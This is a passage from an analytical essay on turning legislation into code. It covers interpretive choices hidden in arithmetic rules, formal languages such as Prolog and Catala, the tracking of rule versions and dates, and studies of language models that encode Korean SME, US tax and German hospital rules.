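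Diver adds that nobody interprets anything when self-executing code takes effect, so any interpretation has to happen earlier, before anyone knows the facts of the case.

Much tax and benefit law seems suited to machine testing because it already consists of arithmetic. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code, which treats the tax code as if it were a program for lawyers and accountants to execute. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) summarises a similar view from the legal scholar Harry Surden, that personal income tax is suitable for computation because officials have little leeway to reach different conclusions. The French tax administration has its own tests, which lawyers wrote, and Bae reports that the Mlang software passed all 476 usable ones for 2018.

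The objection is right about much of the work. Charging 20 per cent on a taxable income of 40,000 requires no meaningful interpretation, but somebody had to decide which receipts make up taxable income. The 476 tests came from the tax administration, so passing them shows that Mlang reproduces the administration's reading of the statute, but not whether the statute allows another.

In 2023, Merigoux and colleagues studied French housing benefits using Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. According to Bae, they used legal analysis and interviews to find "micro-choices", small interpretive decisions within what looks like a calculation. This method can show that someone made a choice, but measuring how many households received a different amount as a result would require running the alternatives on real cases.

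*One Vote, Several Parliaments* applies alternative readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes of 2022. The law first fixes how many proportional seats each party or coalition wins nationally, then spreads those seats over 27 constituencies. If a party's share in one constituency comes to 2.7 seats, it gets two. Any leftover seats go to the parties with the largest fractions, except that a party that has already reached its national total gets no more. The law doesn't specify when to check whether a party has reached that total.

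An official could finish each constituency, leftovers included, before starting the next. Parties then reach their totals in whichever constituencies come first, so the order affects who is elected. Reversing the order replaces six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. Alternatively, the official could hand out the whole seats everywhere and then distribute the leftovers in a second pass, checking the totals each time. In the order that the electoral office's worksheets use, this leaves two seats that no rule in the text assigns. The same defect occurred under an earlier electoral law in 1994, 1996 and 2001. In practice, officials hand out the whole seats everywhere, check the totals once, distribute all the leftovers, and then move surplus seats to parties that are short. Finishing each constituency in turn, in the worksheet order, would have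 changed four of the deputies elected.

The provision contains no obscure words and every operation is arithmetic, so the study is good evidence that arithmetic can need interpreting. It doesn't show that Italian lawyers are free to choose among the three procedures. In the study, a reading is admissible if it performs the operations in the text in an order the text allows, and the study notes that a full legal analysis might rule out everything except the official practice. A program following that practice matched the official winners in 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. But the officials took their procedure from manuals and tradition, and a programmer who had only the statute could have written a different one in good faith.

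"Always" is therefore too strong for a single sentence about a tax rate, but the claim is usually true of longer provisions. The choices tend to occur in predictable places where a reviewer can look for them, such as definitions, the order of steps, rounding and dates.

### When encoders make the choices themselves

A speed limit is about as close to a pure rule as law gets. Speed limits are the subject of *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 conference paper by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers independently wrote programs to issue mock speeding tickets for one car's hour-long commute, using recorded speeds and known limits. Some programs issued no tickets, while the strictest issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

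The programmers could easily compare the car's speed with the limit, but their results diverged because they had to decide, for instance, whether a run of consecutive readings above the limit was one offence or many. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students, and that one group had to implement "the letter of the law". Some students found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers allow a margin of 5 to 10 miles an hour. On hilly roads, the car exceeded the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit.

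The experiment used students without legal training, so it can't show what a traffic authority's own team would produce. It does show that encoders can diverge even when the source text contains a number, if nobody has defined what counts as one offence. The researchers recommended that the legislature or the police write a software specification and test rigorously, which would mean that someone with authority makes such choices before encoding starts.

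A program can follow the text of a law exactly and still change how the law works if it leaves out the margin that police allow. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislatures made some laws on the unspoken assumption that officials would be lenient. They want anyone who automates one part of enforcement to preserve human judgement in another. Leniency can also be set as a number, as with red-light cameras, which often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. With a fixed margin, an officer can no longer excuse a driver rushing to hospital, but he also can't be strict only with drivers he dislikes.

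Legal training doesn't remove the differences either. The near-total mismatch between coders of the Australian Copyright Act, described earlier, shrinks when coders agree on terms in advance. In a two-week experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants first separately encoded the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news. On average, about 4 per cent of their basic terms matched, and none of their rules did. Before the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then separately encoded other sections. This time 58 per cent of their terms matched, but only 1 per cent of their rules. Much of the difference was stylistic. After the researchers tidied up names, tenses and structure, 17 per cent of the rules matched in the first week and 39 per cent in the second.

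Some of the remaining differences were about the law. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it in two. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, so the single condition could mislead anyone who relied on it. With only three coders and different provisions each week, the percentages show little more than the direction of change. On these figures, coders diverged less after agreeing on key terms but still diverged, whereas Bae sums up this line of work as showing that they diverged unless they first agreed on those terms.

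Escher and colleagues tested the usual advice to put a lawyer and a programmer on the same team. They had 15 teams build tools from an excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code that mixed determinate and indeterminate elements. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly built tools that gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards harsher than the statute's, and the participants didn't notice the errors. Practising lawyers with more time might have done better.

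## How a rule is written in a formal language

The encoding of the heating grant is four lines long because the source text is one sentence with one exception. Statutes usually state a general rule first and scatter its exceptions over later sections and schedules. Formal languages for legislation differ mainly in how they handle exceptions and whether they can express duties as well as conditions.

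### If-then rules and the British Nationality Act

A simple way to encode law is to write every rule as one conclusion followed by its conditions:

```
A if B1 and B2 and ... and Bn
```

A fact is a rule with no conditions. Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, runs rules of this form. In 1983 a group at Imperial College London used it to encode the British Nationality Act 1981. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months, without legal help. A fairly self-contained set of 150 rules, on how people acquire citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

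Under section 1(1), a person born in the UK after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a British citizen or settled in the UK. The encoding reads almost like the statute:

```
x acquires British citizenship on date y by section 1.1
    if x was born in the UK
    and x was born on date y
    and y is on or after commencement
    and x has a parent who qualifies under 1.1 on date y
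```

Here x stands for any person and y for any date. Two further rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled residents.

The program works backwards from a question. In the published example, a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds a rule with a matching conclusion, tries to establish each condition, and asks the user for any fact it can't derive. Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and his father is William, so the program next has to establish whether William was a citizen on that day, which leads to more questions. Once the user has confirmed that Peter never renounced or lost his citizenship, the program answers that he is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "why" to see the rule behind a question, or "how" to see the reasoning behind the answer. For vague terms such as "good character", the simplest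 treatment is to answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and leave a person to decide whether he is.

Sadri and her colleagues repeatedly had to revise earlier rules when they reached later sections of the Act. For example, section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, which means a man can become the child's legal father years after the birth. So the team had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent.

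### When "not known" becomes "not true"

Prolog treats a negative condition as true if every attempt to prove the positive one fails. Logicians call this negation as failure, and it works well for most exceptions. For example, section 11(1) turned many existing UK citizens into British citizens when the Act took effect, except for people whom section 11(2) excluded. The encoders added the condition "and not prevented by 11.2", which counts as true for anyone the program can't show to be excluded.

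The method failed for abandoned babies. The Act presumes, "unless the contrary is shown", that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program finds no qualifying parent and infers that the baby was not born to one. It then treats that inference as showing the contrary, and refuses citizenship to the babies the section is meant to protect.

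Sergot and colleagues got around this by defining the contrary as something the program has to establish, namely that both parents are known and neither qualified. If either parent is unknown, the presumption now stands. They were not entirely satisfied with this solution, because the user has to work out the citizenship of any known parent. A more general solution would need full first-order logic, which was much slower to run.

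In the heating grant, storing a missing week of income as zero would be the same mistake. An encoder who uses Prolog has to add "unknown" as a separate result wherever this mistake could happen.

### Default logic and Catala

Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980, deals with such presumptions directly. A default has the form

```
a : b / c
```

and means that if *a* holds, and *b* is consistent with everything known, then *c* follows. For the abandoned baby, *a* is that someone found the baby abandoned in the UK, while *b* and *c* are both that a parent qualified. As long as nothing known rules out a qualifying parent, the program concludes that there was one. It withdraws the conclusion if the parents turn up and neither qualified.

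Later versions rank the defaults so that one can override another. Sarah Lawsky, an American tax scholar, argued that this ranked version fits the way statutes are written. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, used it as the basis of a programming language. Catala combines a base rule and its exceptions in a single expression:

```
⟨ e1, ..., en | condition :- value ⟩
```

The exceptions are e1 to en, and each can have exceptions of its own. The program evaluates the expression as follows:

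1. It evaluates every exception. One that doesn't apply returns "empty", written ∅.
2. If exactly one exception returns a value, that value is the result, and the program ignores the base rule.
3. If two or more return values, the program stops and reports a conflict.
4. If none does, the program tests the base condition. It returns the base value if the condition is true and ∅ if it is false.

The Catala tutorial illustrates this with an invented income tax. Article 5 charges 20 per cent on income up to 100,000 dollars and 40 per cent above that. Article 6 exempts people who earn less than 10,000. For someone with an income of 4,000, Article 5 gives a tax of 800 and Article 6 gives zero. If the encoder writes both as ordinary definitions, the program stops and points to the two conflicting lines of code. One is under Article 6 and the other is under Article 4, which supplies the formula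 that Article 5 uses. The encoder then has to declare that Article 6 is an exception to Article 5:

```
tax = ⟨ ⟨ | income <= 10,000 :- 0 ⟩ | true :- tax under Article 5 ⟩
```

The tutorial later adds an exemption for people with seven or more children. Someone with seven children and an income of 7,000 falls under both exemptions, which would have been a conflict under the 2021 rules. Catala now accepts such cases if the exceptions return the same value.

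The conflict report is useful because ordinary code would hide the problem. When two conflicting provisions apply in a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, the program follows whichever one the programmer wrote first and doesn't report the conflict. Catala makes someone decide which provision prevails. The answer is obvious in the tutorial, but for a real statute the encoder may need to ask the authorised interpreter. The report appears only when somebody runs a case to which both provisions apply, so an untested conflict can stay hidden for years.

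### A house sale under section 121

Merigoux and colleagues tried the language on section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people sell their home without paying tax on some or all of the profit. Subsection (a) requires the seller to have owned the property, and used it as a principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale. Like the tax regulations, the encoding counts two years as 730 days, and the periods of ownership and use don't have to overlap. Paragraph (b)(1) caps this exclusion at $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for a married couple filing a joint return if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years.

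In simplified form, the cap and the exclusion are two expressions:

```
cap       = ⟨ ⟨ | joint return qualifies under (A) :- 500,000 ⟩
              | true :- 250,000 ⟩

exclusion = ⟨ ⟨ | ownership and use tests met :- smaller of gain and cap ⟩
              | true :- 0 ⟩
```

Suppose the house sells at a gain of 300,000, and nobody involved has claimed the exclusion recently.

| Seller | Cap | Excluded | Taxable |
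|---|---|---|---|
| Single, owned and lived in the house for four years | 250,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Couple filing jointly, one owned it, both lived there for four years | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Single, owned it for five years, lived there for 18 months | 250,000 | 0 | 300,000 |

No exception to the cap applies to the single seller who lived there for four years, so the program uses the base value of 250,000. The exception does apply to the couple, and their gain is below the cap. The seller who lived there for 18 months has only about 547 days of use, so the exception in the second expression returns ∅, the base value of zero applies, and the cap makes no difference.

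That zero may still be legally wrong. Subsection (c) gives a partial exclusion to some people who sell early because of a new job or poor health, and this seller might qualify for about three-quarters of the usual cap. Merigoux and colleagues stopped encoding at paragraph (b)(4), after roughly 15 per cent of the section. They expect the rest to be many special cases that fit the same scheme, which seems plausible, but until someone encodes them, the program will return zero without indicating that another subsection might apply.

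The calculation is more complicated for a couple in which only one spouse lived in the house for long enough. Paragraph (b)(2)(B) adds together the limits that each spouse would have had if they had never married. The usual reading gives 250,000 for one and nothing for the other, which leaves 50,000 taxable. To get that result, the program has to apply part of the section a second time as if the couple were single. Statutes often require this kind of hypothetical. The Nationality Act has a clause about people who would have become citizens "but for" having died, and Sergot and colleagues had to write a separate set of rules for people who had died.

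### Duties, permissions and powers

Conditions are enough to encode section 121 because it produces an amount of money. Much law instead tells people what they must or may do. If a council must decide each grant application within 28 days, the duty exists even when the council breaks it. If an encoder writes "the council decides within 28 days" as a fact, the program will be wrong as soon as a decision is late.

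"May" is harder, because it can express a permission or a power. A permission leaves someone free to do something, such as apply by post. A power lets someone change another person's legal position, as when a minister takes away a person's citizenship. Acting without permission usually breaks a rule, whereas acting without the necessary power usually has no legal effect.

Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, shows how an if-then rule can fail to express a limit on a power. Under section 40(5) of the Nationality Act, the Secretary of State must not deprive people of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to keep it. An encoder might write this as "if the minister deprives someone of citizenship, the minister is satisfied". Once a user enters a deprivation, the program infers that the minister must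 have been satisfied, and the provision restrains nobody. Kowalski instead treats it as a constraint, a combination of facts that must never occur:

```
not (minister deprives and not minister is satisfied)
```

The encoder can then add "and the minister is satisfied" to the rules that grant the power. This works well for powers, because the program can treat an improper deprivation as having no effect. It works less well for duties, because a council that decides late, on day 40, has still made a decision, and the law may attach consequences to the delay. Kowalski left open whether constraints could represent positive obligations.

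Duties that arise from a breach cause trouble even for logics designed to express duties. Suppose a lease requires a tenant to pay rent by the first of the month, and to pay a late fee if she misses that date. Standard deontic logic, which philosophers developed in the mid-twentieth century, writes O for "it ought to be that". If p means that she pays on time and f that she pays the fee, an encoder might write:

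```
O(p)              she ought to pay on time
O(p -> not f)     it ought to be that if she pays on time, she pays no fee
not p -> O(f)     if she doesn't pay on time, she ought to pay the fee
not p             she didn't pay on time
```

The top two lines imply that she ought not to pay the fee, and the bottom two imply that she ought to. Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this conflict by chaining the duties as O(p) ⊗ O(f), so the duty to pay the fee takes effect only if she breaks the duty to pay on time.

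A rule is "defeasible" if a stronger rule can override it. The person encoding the rules states which is stronger, much as a Catala programmer marks an exception. If two conflicting rules apply and neither is stronger, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion, whereas Catala stops with an error. The rest of the analysis can continue without the conclusion, but a payments office could overlook the gap more easily than an error.

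### LegalRuleML, L4 and PROLEG

LegalRuleML is an XML format for storing and exchanging legal rules. The standards body OASIS approved it in 2021. Encoders can use it to label a rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, and to record which rules override that rule and what follows a breach. They can also link the rule to its source passage, its author and the period when it applies.

LegalRuleML also has an element called Alternatives, for rival encodings of the same passage. The council could store its four-week average for "weekly income" next to the charity's reading, which uses the latest week, and label each with its author. Software that uses the file then has to select one. LegalRuleML doesn't determine which reading is correct, and it needs a separate program to apply the rules. But if a court later preferred the latest week, the council would already have that version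 on file. Comparing the two readings in Catala would normally mean writing two versions of the definition and running each.

L4 is a programming language for law from Singapore Management University and a group called Legalese. Like Catala, it can calculate results from conditions. It can also state that a party must do something by a deadline and what follows if the party does or doesn't do it, so it can express the tenant's late fee directly. The university has finished its research and Legalese is continuing the work, according to Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026).

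Jersey's drafters deliberately use only a fraction of L4. A drafter rewrites a provision as an if-then statement, a Word macro turns it into L4, and a website draws a map of the conditions. The drafter clicks on each condition to mark it as met or not met, and the map shows whether the legal effect follows. This method requires no coding, but it covers only "and", "or" and "not". The L4 team has also made a first attempt to encode all of Jersey's 2014 charities law.

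PROLEG, which Ken Satoh and colleagues developed in Japan, builds on Prolog and follows the way Japanese judges allocate the burden of proof. It stores general rules and exceptions separately. For example, a landlord can end a lease if the tenant sublets without consent, unless the trust between them survived. The landlord has to prove the subletting, and the tenant has to prove the exception. If the tenant doesn't prove it, the program treats the exception as absent.

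That is negation as failure again, but here it has a legal justification, because a court also has to decide against whichever side fails to prove its point. A benefits office has less reason to treat missing information as false, since it can ask the applicant. PROLEG also has less need for Catala's conflict check. Its conclusions are claims that succeed or fail, so two exceptions that both defeat a claim give the same result. Catala needs the check because two exceptions can give different results, such as different caps on a tax exclusion.

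### Making the code follow the text

Programmers normally arrange code by what it does, but people who encode law often follow the order of the source text and write a separate piece of code for each provision. Researchers call this isomorphism, and *Isomorphism and argumentation* (2009) attributes the demand for it largely to the need to maintain and check the code.

Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, illustrate the benefit of keeping a law's sections separate in code with a British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Another section sets pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. In August 1978, an expert might have summarized the rule as "men over 95 and women over 90", but a program built on that summary would have been wrong within a year. An encoder could use fixed dates of birth instead, but if parliament then changed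 the pensionable age, nothing in the code for this pension would show that it needed updating. If the code keeps the two sections separate, the change has to be made in only one place.

Exceptions make a rule harder to write in a formal language. Section 79(1) of the Housing Act 1985 defines a secure tenancy, and section 79(2) makes that definition subject to a schedule and several other sections. In plain if-then rules, the encoder can fold every exception into one long rule, but that rule then matches no single passage of the Act. Routen and Bench-Capon would keep section 79(2) as a rule about other rules, though the result no longer runs as a simple logic program. A compromise is to name the schedule inside the rule. Thomas Gordon, a researcher in the same field, had objected to this because he thought encoders should model the law, not the layout of the statute. His objection is reasonable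 as far as meaning goes, but a reviewer who has to check the code against the Act still needs to know where each condition came from.

Catala's exceptions remove much of the computing time. Merigoux and colleagues estimate that a typical program of 1,500 lines, including the statutory text, takes about 150 milliseconds to interpret, or half a millisecond to run once compiled. Writing their 350 lines for section 121, which also include the statutory text, took four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers.

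Following the text also makes code harder to reuse. If two benefits acts define income in the same words, code that follows them contains two income calculations. Merging the calculations saves work, but if parliament later changes the definition in only one act, the shared calculation will be wrong for one of the benefits.

A lawyer should be able to check the code against the legal text beside it. Merigoux and colleagues gave 15 law students in Paris a short briefing on section 121 and part of the code. The students responded fairly well to the format but gave mixed answers when asked whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says.

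The full section 121 code in the 2021 paper mistakenly fills in the second spouse's periods of residence from the first spouse's record. If only the first spouse lived in the house, the couple would therefore get the 500,000 cap, and a gain of 300,000 would go untaxed when 50,000 of it should be taxable. The faulty line is in the part that sets up the data, where there is no statutory text to compare it with. Fixing that line would not correct the result, because the code for other joint returns adds 250,000 for each spouse without checking whether that spouse would qualify alone. The tutorial has a smaller error in code that sits beside the legal text. Article 6 exempts people earning "less than" 10,000, but the code also exempts someone earning exactly 10,000, who should pay 2,000. Both programs are demonstrations, not tax systems, but their errors suggest that reviewers should read the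 data-handling code as closely as the encoded provisions.

### What governments actually run

Catala is still at the trial stage in government. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with France's family benefits fund and one with its tax administration. When Merigoux and colleagues wrote in 2021, French income tax ran on about 80,000 lines in the tax administration's own language, from a system designed in 1990, plus 6,000 lines of C. An official French benefits simulator used OpenFisca, which expresses tax and benefit rules in Python, an ordinary programming language. (Merigoux and colleagues compared their own encoding of family benefits with it.)

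Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office can't use the public L4 website for live drafts because they are confidential, but a drafting office could set up a private copy. Jersey's office reports that the Canadian government uses Blawx, another tool for encoding rules, and that some of Jersey's own government systems run on rules engines, software that applies stored rules to each case. LegalRuleML, defeasible deontic logic and PROLEG remain mainly research tools. The languages in everyday use, including the access-control languages companies use to decide who may open a file, mostly test conditions, while other software or people handle duties and breaches of them.

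The difficulty of expressing duties only partly explains the slow uptake. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, blamed the routine amendment and repeal of law, which happen at unpredictable intervals and can suddenly make a correct encoding wrong.

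## Keeping each rule tied to its source and its date

When a legislature or council amends a rule, someone has to find all the code that depends on the old wording. Traceability means keeping records that people can follow from an amended clause to every control the change affects, and from a decision back to the clause that justified it. An applicant whom the council refused can then see which words, and which reading of them, led to the refusal.

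Suppose the council publishes the heating grant as a numbered policy, with the income limit in clause 2. The payment software and the calculator on the council's website both apply that clause. The council raises the limit from 300 to 320, and a technician updates the payment software without knowing about the calculator. The council would now pay a resident whose income averages 310, but the calculator still uses the old limit and shows her as ineligible, so she may never apply. With a list of everything that relies on clause 2, the technician would have known to update the calculator too.

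The list has to include indirect dependencies, such as the separate section that set the age limits for the British pension. If clause 2 uses the definition of income in a national act, the council needs a link to that act too.

### What each link records

| Item | Entry for the income limit |
|---|---|
| Clause identifier | Heating grant policy, clause 2 |
| Wording | "weekly income below 300" |
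| Interpretation relied on | Average of the four complete weeks before the application, before tax |
| Encoding version | 1.3, with a list of the controls that run it |
| Dates | When the council adopted the clause, when it took effect, when the software received it |

An encoded rule needs to be linked to its source clause's wording as well as its identifier, because a clause usually keeps its number when its words change. For example, Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate tax. The rate fell in four steps from 33⅓ per cent in 2018 to 25 per cent in 2022, but stayed in Article 219 throughout (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026, *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*). An encoding linked only to "Article 219" could contain any of the five rates.

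The interpretation needs its own entry too, so that if a court decides that "income" means income after tax, an official can search for every encoding that used the before-tax reading. The record of each decision should include the facts used and the encoding version that produced it. Otherwise, nobody can trace a refusal letter back to the clause.

### Standard identifiers

Akoma Ntoso is an XML format for legislation, parliamentary papers and judgments. It grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments, and OASIS approved it as a standard in 2018. It treats an act as one "work" with many "expressions", each of which is the text in one language as it stood on one date. Every section and paragraph gets an identifier. If parliament renumbers section 5 as section 7, the file can keep the original identifier beside the new one, so existing links still work.

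The European Legislation Identifier, which EU governments agreed in 2012 to introduce, gives legislation permanent web addresses. Publishers build each address from parts such as the type of act, year and number, and can add an article and date to point to one version of a provision. The standard also defines machine-readable statements that one act amends or repeals another, which a forward search uses as its starting point. Adoption is voluntary, and each country designs its own address pattern.

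France's official legal database gives each article a stable identifier, and gives each version of the article its own identifier, start date and end date. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions, and a few articles already have versions that take effect as late as 2031. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office has a system that automatically gives each paragraph an identifier that both people and computers can read. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of its past consolidated statutes, so Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had to take old versions from a privately run website for *Asking For An Old Friend*.

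These standards identify the source text, but the organisation still has to record its interpretation, its encoding version and the date its software received a change.

### Four dates

Suppose the council votes for the higher limit on 10 January, to take effect on 1 April. A resident whose income averages 310 applies on 3 April. The software still contains the old limit, so it rejects her application on 5 April. A technician enters the new limit on 15 April.

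| Date | In the example |
|---|---|
| Enactment | 10 January |
| Entry into force | 1 April |
| Facts being judged | 3 April |
| System learned of the change | 15 April |

The date a rule enters into force doesn't always determine which cases it governs. The EU's data protection regulation entered into force in May 2016 but applied only from 25 May 2018. Bae explains that legal theorists distinguish between a rule being in force and being applicable, and that a repealed rule can remain applicable to things that happened before its repeal. Another resident with an average of 310 applies on 28 March, and an officer reaches his case on 20 April. The limit in force on 20 April is 320, but he may still fall under the limit of 300. That depends on the transitional provision, a clause that says how old and new rules apply around the date of a change.

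A single version number can't replace these dates, because it puts all versions in one order and the dates can put them in different orders. For example, the council might decide in June to backdate the 320 limit to 1 January. Someone who asked in February which limit governed an application of 10 February would have been correctly told 300, while someone who asked in July would be correctly told 320.

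Similarly, on 1 February 2018, the inflation-adjusted US tax amounts for 2018 came from a 2017 document. After Congress reformed the tax code, a new document dated 5 March replaced those amounts for the same tax year. To explain a calculation made in February, an auditor needs to know which document the software was using at the time.

To rerun a past decision, the council retrieves the facts as its records showed them on the day, selects the rule that applied to those facts, and runs the encoding in use at the time. It can then repeat the exercise with what it knows now. For the resident refused on 5 April, the two runs differ:

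| Date of the facts | Knowledge used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | What the system held on 5 April | Refuse |
| 3 April | What the system holds on 20 May | Pay |

The top row explains the refusal, and the bottom row shows that the council owes her the grant. Database designers call a store bitemporal if it can produce both results. This works only if the council adds new entries without overwriting old ones. If an employer corrects a payslip in May and the new figure replaces the old one, nobody can reproduce an April decision that used the old figure. Interpretations of the text need dates for the same reason. Courts usually treat a ruling as stating what the words meant all along, so a ruling in June can change the right answer for April.

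### A Korean firm in March 2017

Small and medium enterprises (SMEs) in South Korea get tax, finance and procurement benefits. On 1 January 2015 the government replaced tests based on employee numbers and capital with a ceiling on three-year average revenue, which varies by industry. Some firms qualified under the old tests but were above the new ceiling.

The rule for those firms is in an addendum, one of the closing provisions of the amending decree. Addenda have the same legal rank as the rest of a decree, but the official publisher prints them at the foot of the consolidated text instead of merging them into it. Article 2 of the 2014 addenda lets firms that were SMEs under the old rules remain SMEs until 31 March 2018.

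The decree fixes status for a year at a time from 1 April, using figures from earlier fiscal years. If such a firm's financial year ends in December, its status in March 2017 therefore depends on its average revenue for 2013 to 2015. If that average is above the ceiling, the firm fails the size test, but the addendum still makes it an SME because it was one under the old rules and the date is before 31 March 2018. An encoder who reads only the main text misses this exception. The addendum is still printed in today's consolidated text, years after its effect ended, so an encoder working from that text could wrongly apply it to later dates.

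Bae measured how much this matters by writing a program for the SME rules and comparing its results with what listed companies stated about themselves in their annual reports. Bae didn't write these statements, so they provide an independent check. The data cover 10,901 annual reports from 1,677 companies between 2015 and 2023. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of the statements without the addendum and 89 to 90 per cent with it. Over all nine years, the addendum raised agreement only from 87.8 to 88.9 per cent, because it had expired for most of that period.

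Using the right revenue ceilings mattered less than accounting for the decree's addendum. In 2025 the government raised the ceiling for 16 of 44 industry categories. When Bae applied these later ceilings to the earlier years, only 3.5 per cent of size decisions changed, and agreement on the size test rose from 85.3 to 85.8 per cent.

The program can agree with a company's statement and still be legally wrong, because the statements are self-assessments that the financial audit doesn't cover, and some are probably incorrect. The program also omits the ownership tests, which exclude many firms in large business groups. In a sample of the remaining disagreements, about a third seemed to result from those tests.

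### One addendum, two readings

A firm that outgrows the ceiling normally keeps SME status for a three-year grace period. Paragraph 2 of the addendum says that firms it protects "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the grace rule. This could mean either that a protected firm gets the grace period only when its protection ends, in April 2018, or that it never gets it. Bae, who isn't a lawyer, encoded the stricter reading.

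The readings give different results in 189 firm-years, from 78 companies. The companies' statements match the stricter reading in 130 of them and the generous one in 59. A company that says it isn't an SME gives up benefits, so it has probably thought about the question. By contrast, nine companies claimed SME status in all three years when the readings differed, and eight of them repeated word for word the sentence they had used while the protection still applied.

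This is decent evidence of how companies applied the provision, but it is sensitive to errors in how software extracted the statements. Before an audit corrected those errors, the split was almost even, at 104 to 113. A practising lawyer who reviewed the text also preferred the stricter reading, but Bae found no court or ministry ruling on the point, and companies have no authority to settle it. It is sensible to follow Bae in stating which reading is used and reporting the results under both. Overall agreement is 89.1 per cent under the stricter reading, with an added rule that allows the grace period only once, and 88.5 per cent under the other.

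Bae also had to choose when the ordinary grace period begins, and chose the start date that fitted the statements better. Choosing a date this way can make a program look more accurate than it is, so Bae split the companies into random halves 1,000 times, chose a start date on one half and tested it on the other. The same date fitted better every time, with a median gain of 1.8 percentage points on the test half. The result therefore didn't depend on which companies were used, but it could still reflect a mistake that most of them share.

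### Rules that models wrote

Bae then gave four language models different selections of the law and asked them to write the SME rule as Python functions. The main comparison, planned in advance, was between a short list of three provisions, each in the correct version, and a fuller set that followed references into lower-ranking rules and included addenda still in effect. The fuller set met the criterion for being better in eight of 14 comparisons across years, groups of firms and measures, but only for one or two of the four models each time, so Bae reports no general advantage.

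One reason is that a model can reach the right answer through the wrong provision. One input field recorded whether a company had been an SME before 2015. Without the addendum, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash often used that field to start the ordinary grace period, which gives the same result until 2018. When Bae removed the field, the model's agreement with the statements of protected companies fell from 78 to 51 per cent. Tracing a decision back to its clause would reveal the problem, which a check of outcomes alone would miss in the years up to 2017.

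Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 mostly didn't take this route. For protected companies in 2015, its functions agreed with 93.5 per cent of the statements when the model had the fuller set and 34.8 per cent when it had the short list. Supplying the transitional provision can therefore make a large difference, depending on what the model would do without it.

The fuller set also looked better when measured against Bae's own program, where Gemini's lead with it was 2.1 percentage points, than against the companies' statements, where the lead was 0.6. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a function that matches Bae's program more closely also reproduces its mistakes.

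### The date in US tax and German hospital rules

In US income tax, the yearly amounts come from documents that the tax authority normally issues in the autumn for the following year. A program that picks the latest document issued before the filing date would have picked the wrong one in all 11 tax years that Bae checked. Selecting by the tax year each document covers would have been right every time. In a research tax calculator, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1 per cent on half of 2,000 invented returns. Gemini could supply most of the amounts without the documents, though. Its functions matched the calculator to within a dollar on 97.0 per cent of returns when it was given no legal text and 97.3 per cent when it was given the right documents.

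German hospitals may bill for certain operations only if they expect to perform a minimum number of them. The current rule includes past thresholds along with present ones. For breast cancer surgery, it sets no minimum for 2022 and 2023, a minimum of 50 for 2024, and a final minimum of 100. In the years when a threshold changed, functions that Gemini wrote from the current text therefore scored the same as those based on the version in force at the time.

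The harder part of the German rule is the human finding of "justified substantial doubts", which insurers need before they can reject a hospital's forecast. The share of hospital sites that got permission despite being below the threshold and having no exception rose from 34 per cent for 2021 to 64 per cent for 2022, after the rule began letting hospitals cite the pandemic. Bae doesn't claim that this change caused the rise. Across 7,845 decisions, the threshold rule agrees with the insurers at most 89.8 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "permitted" would agree with them 91.7 per cent of the time, but would miss every refusal.

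### Can models find the right version?

Many legal AI tools use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model with the question. Cymbler and colleagues tested 11 models on 209 questions about French tax figures at past dates. Given only the current text, the models answered an average of 2.7 per cent correctly, a result that was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had selected questions whose answers were missing from that text. The average rose to 98.3 per cent when the software searched a database of old versions and selected the version by date. The questions stated the date, and 84 per cent of them also gave the article number, so less precise questions could be much harder. The researchers work for technology companies with an interest in such systems.

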